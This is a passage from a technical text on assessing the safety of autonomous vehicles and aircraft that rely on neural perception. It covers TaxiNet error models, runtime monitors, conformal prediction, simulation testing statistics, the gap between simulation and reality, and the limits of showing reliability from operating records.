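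$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times 0.675 + 0.010 \times 0.304 \approx 0.2658.$$

In the model, the aircraft is now in the band to the right of centre and heading right.

**Step 2.** A second right turn would take the heading past 35 degrees. The same three pairs of outputs cause it, but the probabilities now come from the rows for an aircraft that is right of centre and heading right:

$$0.339 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times 0.377 + 0.001 \times 0.107 \approx 0.0368.$$

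The probability of both turns is 0.2658 × 0.0368 ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%. Two left turns in a row add almost nothing to this probability. The aircraft cannot leave the taxiway before the third step, and continuing the calculation gives a probability of about 0.9% that it has left by then.

Nearly all of the heading risk depends on one cell of the matrix, the 211 images in which the aircraft was heading right and the output was "left". The opposite error never occurred. TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show this difference. Correcting the errors on those 211 images would improve safety more than correcting the errors on the 744 images in which the output was "straight".

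#### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity inside the network that occurred alongside large errors. One pattern occurred on 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. If an image triggers one of the chosen patterns, the system rejects it and takes a new image. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

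The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. On those images, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the share of rightward headings misclassified as "left" fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. With the new matrices, the hand calculation gives a heading failure by the second step in about 0.43% of runs, less than half the original figure.

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the system would very rarely abort. In their model, each new image has the same 17.9% chance of rejection, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive images show almost the same scene in the same light. If low sun caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well, and the system will abort far more often than the model predicts.

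#### Why the confidence intervals stop at four steps

The figure of 0.675 is an estimate from a sample, so the 1% is also an estimate. To estimate this uncertainty, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a program that calculates a confidence interval for the probability of failure. PRISM could analyse 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, but FACT could not analyse more than four steps within a two-hour limit.

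FACT solves a much harder problem. It treats the matrix entries as unknowns, 17 of them in the version without the guard, and derives a single formula for the probability of failure in terms of all of them. The formula grows rapidly with the number of steps, and FACT must then search for the highest and lowest values it can take, given the counts.

Even for four steps, the researchers had to leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data, such as a left heading with the output "right". A mistake with zero cases in 2,101 images could still have a true rate of up to 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Leaving these mistakes out made little difference to the heading property over three steps, the only case the researchers could check, but it could matter more over a long taxi route.

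Peper and colleagues build a model from complete recorded runs. The model gives each probability a range and is valid at a stated confidence level, so it includes uncertainty from the start. However, they too have to divide continuous positions into bands, because current tools handle continuous models poorly.

### What the error rates leave out

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images represent those the aircraft will encounter and that conditions will not change. Neither assumption is likely to hold at a new airport or in a new season.

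The Markov chain also assumes that errors are independent from one step to the next. Chakraborty and Bansal found a counterexample in a flight simulator, using a related taxiing network and a camera on the aircraft's right wing. When the aircraft was on one part of the runway, the network treated a side marking as the centre line, and the controller steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed its task.

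A marking like this makes an error nearly certain in one place and causes none elsewhere, and the error persists for as long as the marking is in view. A confusion matrix for the whole runway would average this into a modest error rate everywhere. If the output is wrong 10.7% of the time, the probability of three errors in a row is 0.12% when errors are independent, but could be close to 10.7% when a single marking causes all of them.

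The model also draws the distance error and the heading error separately, although a blurred image will probably make both estimates worse. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a joint matrix for the two would be more precise, but it would need more images, because the 11,108 images would be divided among 15 combinations of position and heading.

### Separating bright from dark

Some of the dependence between errors comes from conditions that engineers can identify, such as lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a confusion matrix for each group. The network's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight in the dark, the network output "centre, left" for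 621 images and the correct "centre, straight" for 499.

They then calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each. The figures are for the worst distribution of starting positions in which the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of being centred and straight.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
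| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled row uses a single matrix for all the images, as the 2023 analysis did, which is equivalent to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next. The pooled figure is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxies only in bright conditions, and little more than half the correct figure for one that taxies only in the dark. Restricting taxiing to bright conditions would improve safety more here than the runtime guard did, provided the system can recognise when it is too dark.

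To combine periods, Watson and colleagues summarise each one with two quantities for every starting state: the probability $b$ of failing during the period, and the probabilities $A$ of ending in each of the other states. Two periods in sequence then have the summary

$$A = A_1A_2, \qquad b = b_1 + A_1b_2.$$

Suppose an aircraft has a 3% chance of failing in the first period, a 90% chance of ending it in the centre and a 7% chance of ending it off-centre. Its chance of failing in the second period is 20% if it starts in the centre and 50% if it starts off-centre. The total chance of failure is then 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.07 × 0.5, or 24.5%. Once the summaries exist, trying another sequence takes very little computing.

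When a designer does not know the sequence in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting position that limits the failure probability of every type of period to at most $\varepsilon$ and that holds again at the end of any period without a failure. The probability of a failure in any $k$ periods, in any order, is then at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For bright periods alone they could use $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which gives less than 5% for five periods. For an arbitrary mixture of bright and dark periods they used 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% for five periods. This bound is valid but too high to be of much use, except as a reason not to taxi in the dark.

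The same method showed that a simulated racing car could fail in 33.8% of runs on a circuit of four left turns but in 6.9% on a circuit of four right turns. Comparisons like this are more reliable than the percentages, which Watson and colleagues advise taking "with a grain of salt" because their models of motion are so simple.

Splitting the data works only if an expert picks the right conditions. TaxiNet performed worse on dark images, but a runway marking misled Chakraborty and Bansal's network in the morning and not at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Elsewhere on the same runway, the network failed at night because it could not detect the centre line. To separate these cases, engineers would need a matrix for each combination of light and place, and each matrix would be based on fewer images.

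### Assuming nothing about the network

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* starts from the controller and the rules of motion for a taxiing aircraft, and does not use error rates. A model checker first confirms that the aircraft never fails if perception is perfect. The method then allows the network to output anything, works backwards from the failures and records which outputs would make a failure unavoidable. Excluding those outputs gives the weakest condition that any network must meet to keep the aircraft safe.

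The condition is often much looser than "be correct". In a version with three position bands, for example, an aircraft that is right of centre and heading right has to turn left at once. Three of the nine possible pairs of position and heading outputs lead the controller to do that: "right, right", "right, straight" and "centre, right". The last two are wrong but harmless. Engineers can train and test a network against this list instead of requiring the exact answer.

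The condition can also serve as a runtime monitor that stops the aircraft before it acts on a dangerous output. With three position bands, the monitor has seven states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 bands, the monitor has 301 states and takes about 80 seconds to generate.

The monitor receives the network's outputs but not the aircraft's true position. It can still guarantee safety, because the outputs determine the commands and, in the model, the commands determine the position. In effect, it tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning from a known starting point. The aircraft needs a camera because dead reckoning isn't reliable enough on a real taxiway. A gust of wind or a slippery patch would make the monitor's position estimate wrong, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

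The monitor also interrupts journeys. The paper calculates how often it would stop the aircraft for two versions of the network. For both, the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. Multiplying the error rates published with the monitor gives a stop by the second step in nearly 8% of runs. The scheme therefore keeps the aircraft safe only if stopping on a taxiway is safe, and the airport has to tolerate frequent stops.

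### Bounding the error with conformal prediction

A third approach measures how large the network's errors are and then treats anything up to that size as possible. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for finding such a bound. It needs $N$ past errors and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take as the bound the one in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

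where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error will be no larger than this bound with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose engineers record 19 taxi runs and note the largest distance error in each. The three highest figures are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 metres. For a 90% guarantee, the bound is the 18th smallest error (20 × 0.9 = 18), which is 1.1 metres. For 95% it is the 19th, 1.6 metres. A 99% guarantee would require the 20th smallest of 19 errors, so there is no bound until the engineers collect more data.

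If the new run and the other 19 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. This holds for any distribution of errors and regardless of how the network works.

Successive images within a run are not exchangeable, since one error often leads to another. Taking the largest error in each run avoids this problem because it leaves one number per run. The guarantee then covers the whole run, including persistent errors, which the Markov chain models as unlikely coincidences.

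The 90% is an average over the new run and the 19 old ones. An unlucky set of 19 could make the bound too low. There is about an 8% chance that the bound would cover fewer than 80% of future runs. Conformal prediction therefore merges the satisfaction probability and the confidence into one number. This variation matters much less with 1,500 runs, where the true coverage of a 95% bound is usually within about one percentage point of 95%.

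#### Bounds that depend on the state

If most of the errors occur in one place, a single bound for the whole run is needlessly loose everywhere else. Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions, split the tolerated miss rate among them, and calculate a bound for each. With five regions and a total miss rate of 5%, each region might get 1%. The chance that any bound fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, so all the bounds hold throughout at least 95% of runs. A search program chooses the regions, using separate runs so that the choice does not bias the bounds. Geng and colleagues then calculate which states the system can reach, allowing any error up to the bound for the current region.

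They compared their method with an earlier one whose bounds depend on time instead of position. The first test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Of the 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 to check them. In the second test, a one-tenth-scale model racing car used a laser sensor to take a corner.

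| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time (hours) | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |

Smaller sets are better because they are less likely to include a crash that could never happen. On Mountain Car the sets shrank by about 21% but took five times as much computation. With only two regions, they were much larger than those of the older method. On the racing car the improvement was half a percent. The calculation showed that the car stays about 21 cm from the wall, compared with 20 cm for the best time-based result. The method seems worthwhile when errors depend strongly on position, but the more realistic test gives little reason to prefer it.

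Geng and colleagues present the blurred images as a test of distribution shift, because the network had not been trained on blur. However, they also calculated the bounds from blurred runs, so the guarantee covers that amount of blur and would not extend to a dirtier lens. It also applies only to the controller that produced the runs, since a different controller would take the car through different states. The model of the racing car's motion leaves out slipping.

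*Conformal Safety Shielding* combines several of these ideas.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces a perception network's single estimate of the state with a set of possible states, and a shield allows or blocks each action based on the whole set. Measured error rates give the probability of each set, so a model checker can analyse the shielded system.

### How the guarantees compare

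| Method | What engineers measure | What they can claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates in a Markov chain | How often each wrong output occurs | An estimated probability of failure | Representative images, independent errors, a correct model of motion |
| Assumption generation | Nothing about the network | No failures as long as the monitor is running | A known start, an exact model of motion, a safe way to stop |
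| Conformal prediction | The largest errors in each run | At least 95% of runs stay within a calculated set | New runs that resemble the old ones, a correct model of motion |

Only the Markov chain gives a probability of failure for a system that sometimes fails, which makes it the most useful of these methods for comparing designs. Assumption generation gives the strictest guarantee but may stop the aircraft too often to be practical. Unlike the Markov chain, conformal prediction does not require errors to be independent from one step to the next, but it needs many recorded runs when the tolerated failure rate is low. A 99.999% guarantee, like the one in the earlier example of rear-end crashes, needs at least 99,999 runs.

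A Markov chain can produce equally small probabilities from 11,108 images, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive outputs. The probability of five successive outputs of "left" for an aircraft heading right is then about 1 in 70,000. If one runway marking can cause all five errors, the true probability could be thousands of times higher. Engineers can find out whether this happens only by recording complete runs and checking how long the errors last.

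## What testing by simulation can show

Recording thousands of complete runs with a real aircraft takes too long, but a simulator can produce them overnight. Each simulated run also includes the whole closed loop, so testers do not have to assume that errors are independent. If a runway marking misleads the network for five seconds, the error lasts five seconds in the simulation too, provided that the simulator reproduces the marking.

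Engineers run simulations to find runs that violate the specification, which is called falsification, or to estimate how often violations occur. Statistical model checking makes this estimate using random runs from the environment model. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulated driving differs from real driving, and warns that finding failures and estimating risk require different evidence.

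### Searching for failures

A falsification program simulates one situation, calculates the robustness score, then changes the situation to lower the score. For the braking car, it might make the vehicle ahead brake harder, then shorten the starting gap, until the two vehicles collide. One collision disproves the claim that the simulated car never crashes, and engineers can replay the run to find the cause.

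A search that finds no violation does not establish an upper bound on the probability of failure, even after 10,000 runs. The program chooses each run based on earlier results, so the runs are not a random sample of what the car will meet. Suppose the car always fails on wet roads at night, which make up 5% of its driving, and the search starts on a dry road at noon. The program may keep making the vehicle ahead brake harder, because each change lowers the score a little, and never try a wet night. Ten thousand runs sampled at random from the car's driving would have included about 500 failures.

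### Counting failures in random runs

To get a bound, engineers draw every run independently from the environment model, for example with a Scenic program. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a run violates the specification. As in the earlier example of 300 clean runs, the 95% bound is the value of $\theta$ at which $n$ runs without a violation would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05.$$

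For small $\theta$, $\ln(1-\theta)$ is close to $-\theta$, which gives

$$\theta \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At 99.9% confidence the same steps give $\ln 1000/n$, or about $6.9/n$. A carmaker that needs to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 has to complete about 300,000 runs without a failure at 95% confidence, or 690,000 at 99.9%. The higher confidence takes only about 2.3 times as many runs, but showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many at any fixed confidence level.

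This works only if the runs are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that successive decisions by a car's software may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation. An hour of driving with ten decisions a second contains 36,000 decisions but perhaps only one rainstorm. Counting whole runs, each with newly drawn conditions, is safer than counting decisions.

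When some runs fail, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. For $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper bound is the value of $\theta$ at which $k$ failures or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\theta^i(1-\theta)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

Suppose 2 runs out of 1,000 fail, an observed rate of 0.2%. If the true rate were 0.63%, the probability of no failures would be 0.2%, of one failure 1.1%, and of two failures 3.6%, for a total of 4.9%. The upper bound is therefore about 0.63%, and the car satisfies its specification in at least 99.37% of runs. With no failures, the bound would have been 0.30%. To get back to that bound after two failures, the engineers would need about 2,100 runs in total. The same calculation gives the earlier figure of 34% for a car that passes five braking tests out of seven.

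### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a car fails in less than 1% of runs. It can do this with 299 runs and no failures, 473 runs and at most one failure, or 628 runs and at most two. Any of these plans is sound if the team chooses it in advance, because a car that fails in exactly 1% of runs would then pass only about 5% of the time.

But the team might plan 299 runs, see a failure, extend the test to 473, see another, and extend it to 628. A car with a 1% failure rate now has three chances to pass and a 9.3% probability of passing at one of them. The team would report 95% confidence when the true figure is under 91%. With no limit on extensions, the car would almost certainly pass eventually. Throwing away bad results is worse. If a team runs ten batches of 300 and reports only one with no failures, the same car has about a 40%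 chance of producing such a batch.

The simplest remedy is to set the number of runs beforehand. A team can also plan several checks and divide the 5% among them, or use a statistical method that stays valid whenever testing stops. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) cites a method of this kind for comparing robot control programs. Whichever remedy a team uses, it must restart its count from zero after fixing a fault, because the repaired software is a new system.

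### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate by making dangerous situations more frequent in the test and then correcting the estimate for the change. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in 1 run in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those runs and in no others. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000, so ten million random runs would produce about 100 crashes.

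Now suppose the engineers put a cut-in into half of the runs. Only 2,000 runs then produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash receives a weight, equal to the natural probability of the situation divided by its probability in the test:

$$w = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002.$$

The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 1 in 100,000. This matches the true rate and is about as precise as an estimate from ten million random runs.

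Long drives in traffic are harder to test, because the method becomes much less efficient as the number of random choices grows. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore changed the behaviour of only one nearby car at critical moments and otherwise let the surrounding cars behave as they do in recorded traffic. The researchers used a simplified model of the tested car to predict which moves would endanger it. They altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the tested car, and each test covered 400 metres of driving.

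| Driving program | Tests with natural traffic | Tests with importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from standard traffic models | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

These figures are for simulated highways in dry, daylight conditions, at speeds of 72 to 144 km/h. The required precision was modest, with a 90% confidence interval that extended 30% either side of the estimated crash rate. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times at each of three settings, the average speed-up for the second program ranged from 15,000 to 62,000. They counted how many tests it took for the estimated error to become small enough. Because this stopping rule depends on the results, it can end a test too early if the crashes with the largest weights have not yet occurred.

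#### When the sampling misses a failure mode

Suppose the car in the cut-in example has another fault and sometimes fails to detect a white lorry against a low sun. This situation also occurs in 1 run in 10,000, and the car crashes in half of these runs, so the true crash rate is 6 in 100,000. If the test program never includes a low sun, the estimate will stay at 1 in 100,000 no matter how many runs the engineers add.

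The situation is only slightly better if the 1,000 runs without a cut-in follow natural conditions. There is a 95% chance that none of them includes a crash with a lorry, and the engineers will then report 1 in 100,000 with a small margin of error. In the other 5% of cases there is usually one such crash, and its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 1 in 1,000. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but nearly every individual estimate is badly wrong.

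Feng and colleagues mix in natural behaviour even at critical moments and recommend drawing about half of the altered car's manoeuvres from it. This limits the damage when the simplified model is wrong about which moves are dangerous, but it does not reveal faults that nobody thought of. Engineers can at least report the results of the ordinary runs separately. By the $3/n$ rule, 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure show only that unforeseen failures occur in fewer than 0.3% of runs, a limit 300 times the crash rate they would have reported.

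### Scenario catalogues and coverage

Carmakers often test from a catalogue of scenarios instead of sampling at random. An entry might be "a car cuts in 10 to 30 metres ahead", and testers choose particular distances and speeds to try. Coverage is the share of entries, or of combinations of values, that they have tested.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testers cannot determine from coverage when to stop or how much risk remains. Coverage depends partly on arbitrary choices. If testers divide speeds into steps of 10 km/h, they may reach 100% coverage with half the tests that steps of 5 km/h would require for the same car. Even with full coverage, testers do not know the failure rate, because coverage does not account for how often each scenario occurs on the road.

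The missing information is the probability $P_i$ of each scenario in normal operation. With it, testers can combine the failure rates $\theta_i$ of the separate scenarios into an overall rate, in the same way as the rates for sun and rain:

$$\theta = \sum_i P_i\,\theta_i.$$

Within each scenario they must also sample distances and speeds as they naturally occur, or correct for the difference with importance weights.

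Zhao and colleagues also question whether catalogues are better than random testing at making cars safer. Suppose a catalogue has 100 scenarios, each tested ten times, and a fault affects 5% of the variants of one scenario. The catalogue tests have a 40% chance of finding it. If that scenario makes up 1 run in 1,000 on the road, 1,000 random tests have only a 5% chance. If it makes up 1 run in 10, random testing has a 99% chance, while the catalogue's is still 40%. Catalogues are good at exposing faults in rare situations, but fixing those faults may do little for the overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years.

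Rare situations may also matter less for self-driving cars than people expect. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite research in which over 90% of these cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They recommend checking basic skills with a fixed set of scenarios, like a driving test, and estimating the crash rate by importance sampling.

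Careful selection can make a small catalogue more representative. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects 118 test cases from about 56,000 recorded 15-second stretches of American driving, including 90 crashes. The method picks cases that cover unusual situations and weights them so that together they resemble the full set. This seems a fair way to compare cars on a manageable number of tests, but it cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate. Even if the 118 cases were a random sample, passing all of them would show only that the car fails in less than 2.5% of runs. The set also leaves out crashes that involved a single vehicle.

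### Where simulation and reality differ

The bounds so far apply only to the simulated car. Lambertenghi and colleagues group the possible differences between simulation and reality by the part of the test they affect: the road and weather, other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its position, the car's motion, and the computer that runs the software. For example, simulated drivers may always give way, or simulated brakes may respond without delay.

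If driving in the simulator is easier than in reality, it produces false confidence, because the car passes tests that it would fail on the road. If it is harder, it produces false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator. Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that either is accurate, since they may share mistakes.

A realistic-looking simulator can still produce the wrong test result. Making its images more realistic may not change how the car drives. If the car brakes at the last moment, a small timing error in the simulator may determine whether it hits something. Of the 235 studies in the review, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to run the same car through matching simulated and physical tests, and to report how often it passes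 one and fails the other.

Running more simulations cannot correct a biased simulator. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests, a rate of 3.4%. After improvements to the simulator, 50,000 simulated runs put the rate between 2.7% and 3.0%, but that range applies only to the simulator. The road tests alone are compatible with any rate from about 2% to 5.4%.

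### Adding the gap to the bound

Paired tests make it possible to include the gap in the claim. If a car fails on the road, then it either fails in the matching simulation as well or passes there and fails only in reality. Therefore

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{passes in simulation, fails in reality}).$$

Suppose a car has no failures in 5,300 simulated runs. The probability that it fails in simulation is then below 0.1%, at 99.5% confidence. Suppose also that in 300 paired tests, there is no case where the car passes in simulation but fails in reality. The probability of such a case is then below 1.03%, at 95.5% confidence. Adding the two bounds puts the real failure rate below 1.13%. The chances of error, 0.5% and 4.5%, add up to 5%, so this bound holds at 95% confidence.

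Even without simulation, 300 physical tests with no failures would have given a bound of 1.0%. When failures are rare and each test only records a pass or a fail, uncertainty about the gap between simulation and reality cancels any benefit from the simulator.

Simulation can reduce the number of physical tests needed when attempts can earn partial credit and the simulated scores predict the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had a robot arm pick up toy kitchen objects and gave partial credit for attempts such as grasping an object but failing to release it. They averaged the scores from many simulations, then corrected this average by the mean difference between real and simulated scores in 60 paired trials.

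| Control program | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

The two tests of the general-purpose program used the same arm and simulator, and differed only in that one left out the hardest starting position. Without that position, the correlation disappeared. The simulator had predicted that the hardest position was hard, but not which attempts would succeed from the easier ones. A correlation measured on one set of tests may therefore not hold for another. The guarantee also requires the simulated and real objects to come from the same distribution, but most of the simulated objects came from a separate online collection.

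*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in the real samples needed. It compares real driving logs with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For the closest distance to other road users at junctions, 138 paired samples gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples alone. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9. Badithela and colleagues caution that such intervals are not guaranteed to reach their stated confidence when samples are limited. The closest distance is also a useful warning sign rather than a measure of how often crashes occur.

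The number of physical tests a team needs depends on the size of the gap between simulation and reality. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) derives a limit on the data needed to certify a control program. The limit rises as the gap grows or as the safety margin in simulation shrinks.

#### Building the gap into the simulator

Engineers can also measure the gap between the machine's real and simulated motion and add it to the simulator. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, give the same command to a robot and to a simple model of it, and measure how far apart the two are one time step later. The largest difference in $N$ samples covers at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of future steps with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is the zero-failure formula again. With 300 samples, it covers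 at least 99% of steps at 95% confidence. They then disturb every step of the simulation by a random amount up to that size. Controllers that passed this test worked on wheeled robots and a four-legged robot without further tuning.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) lets the bound on the gap between the simulator and the real machine vary with the machine's state and the command, so it can be tight where the simulator is accurate. The guarantee covers the average next state, so the gap at an individual step may exceed the bound.

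A bound that holds for most individual steps can still be exceeded in most runs. A 30-second run with ten steps a second has 300 steps. If 1% of steps exceed the bound independently of one another, about 95% of runs contain at least one that does. Engineers would need around 90,000 samples of individual steps to keep that figure below 1%. Recording the largest difference in each complete run, as in the conformal method for taxiing aircraft, is more efficient because 300 runs are then enough.

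Simulating random disturbances can also understate the effect of a steady error. Suppose the simulator assumes braking of 8 m/s² and the real car achieves 7.5. In each tenth of a second, the real car loses 0.05 m/s less speed than the simulated one, so after two seconds it is travelling 1 m/s faster. Random disturbances of up to 0.05 m/s in either direction every tenth of a second mostly cancel out, and typically change the speed by only about 0.13 m/s over two seconds. Engineers therefore need to simulate disturbances that always push the same way, or calculate every state the disturbances could lead to.

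## What operating records can show

Miles driven on real roads need no correction for the gap between simulation and reality. But serious failures are rare, so a record long enough to measure how often they happen may take years to build up, and by then the engineers have usually changed the software.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the problem for software in aircraft, trains and power stations. A common target for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this target reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. They doubted that anyone could show that a system meets the target.

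Suppose a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer had no opinion about its failure rate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the probability of it running for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without one.

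Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA with classical statistics. If a system is allowed to fail in only one ten-hour flight in a billion, engineers who test a single copy will wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they test 10,000 copies. They allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 1.3 years of testing. The exception does not cover flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

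Engineers also hoped to fix each fault as it appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. For one program, Butler and Finelli found that the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 fixes, but that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system in which the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the mean time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can put a limit on how bad that fault might be.

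Other evidence helps, such as proofs or a developer's good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even all of it together falls far short of supporting a claim of a billion hours. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such software. Guidelines for British nuclear plants, for example, barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plants also needed separate protection.

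### How many miles a human-level death rate requires

Human drivers set a much easier target than airliners do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, put the American death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. (This is about a third of the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed.) With the same zero-failure bound as for simulated runs, the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death is

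$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer, and about 43 people would die. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling cars to the public.

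Fleets have since grown. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. This does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo drives most of those miles while already carrying members of the public.

A large improvement is also much easier to show than a small one. By the same statistics, showing that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers takes 275 million miles if nobody dies, 435 million after one death and 578 million after two. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would expect about one death in 435 million miles, so it could plausibly meet the requirement at that point. We could then be fairly confident that it was safer than human drivers, even though its exact death rate would still be very uncertain.

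Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles for less serious outcomes. Kalra and Paddock give human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it beats the injury rate after about 4 million miles with no reported injuries, and the crash rate after about 1.6 million miles with no reported crashes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

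The 275 million miles figure is calculated without any evidence the engineers had before the road test, such as verification of the emergency braking or millions of simulations. A Bayesian analysis can include such evidence, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which states how plausible every possible death rate seemed beforehand. Nobody has grounds for so much detail, so analysts tend to pick a convenient curve. When deaths are rare, there is too little data to correct a bad choice.

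Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. Let $X$ be the unknown probability of a death per mile. The assessor states only that

$$P(X \le \epsilon) = \theta \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge p_l) = 1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the engineering goal for the death rate, and $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that the developers achieved it. The floor $p_l$ is the lowest rate any car could have, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these two statements. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

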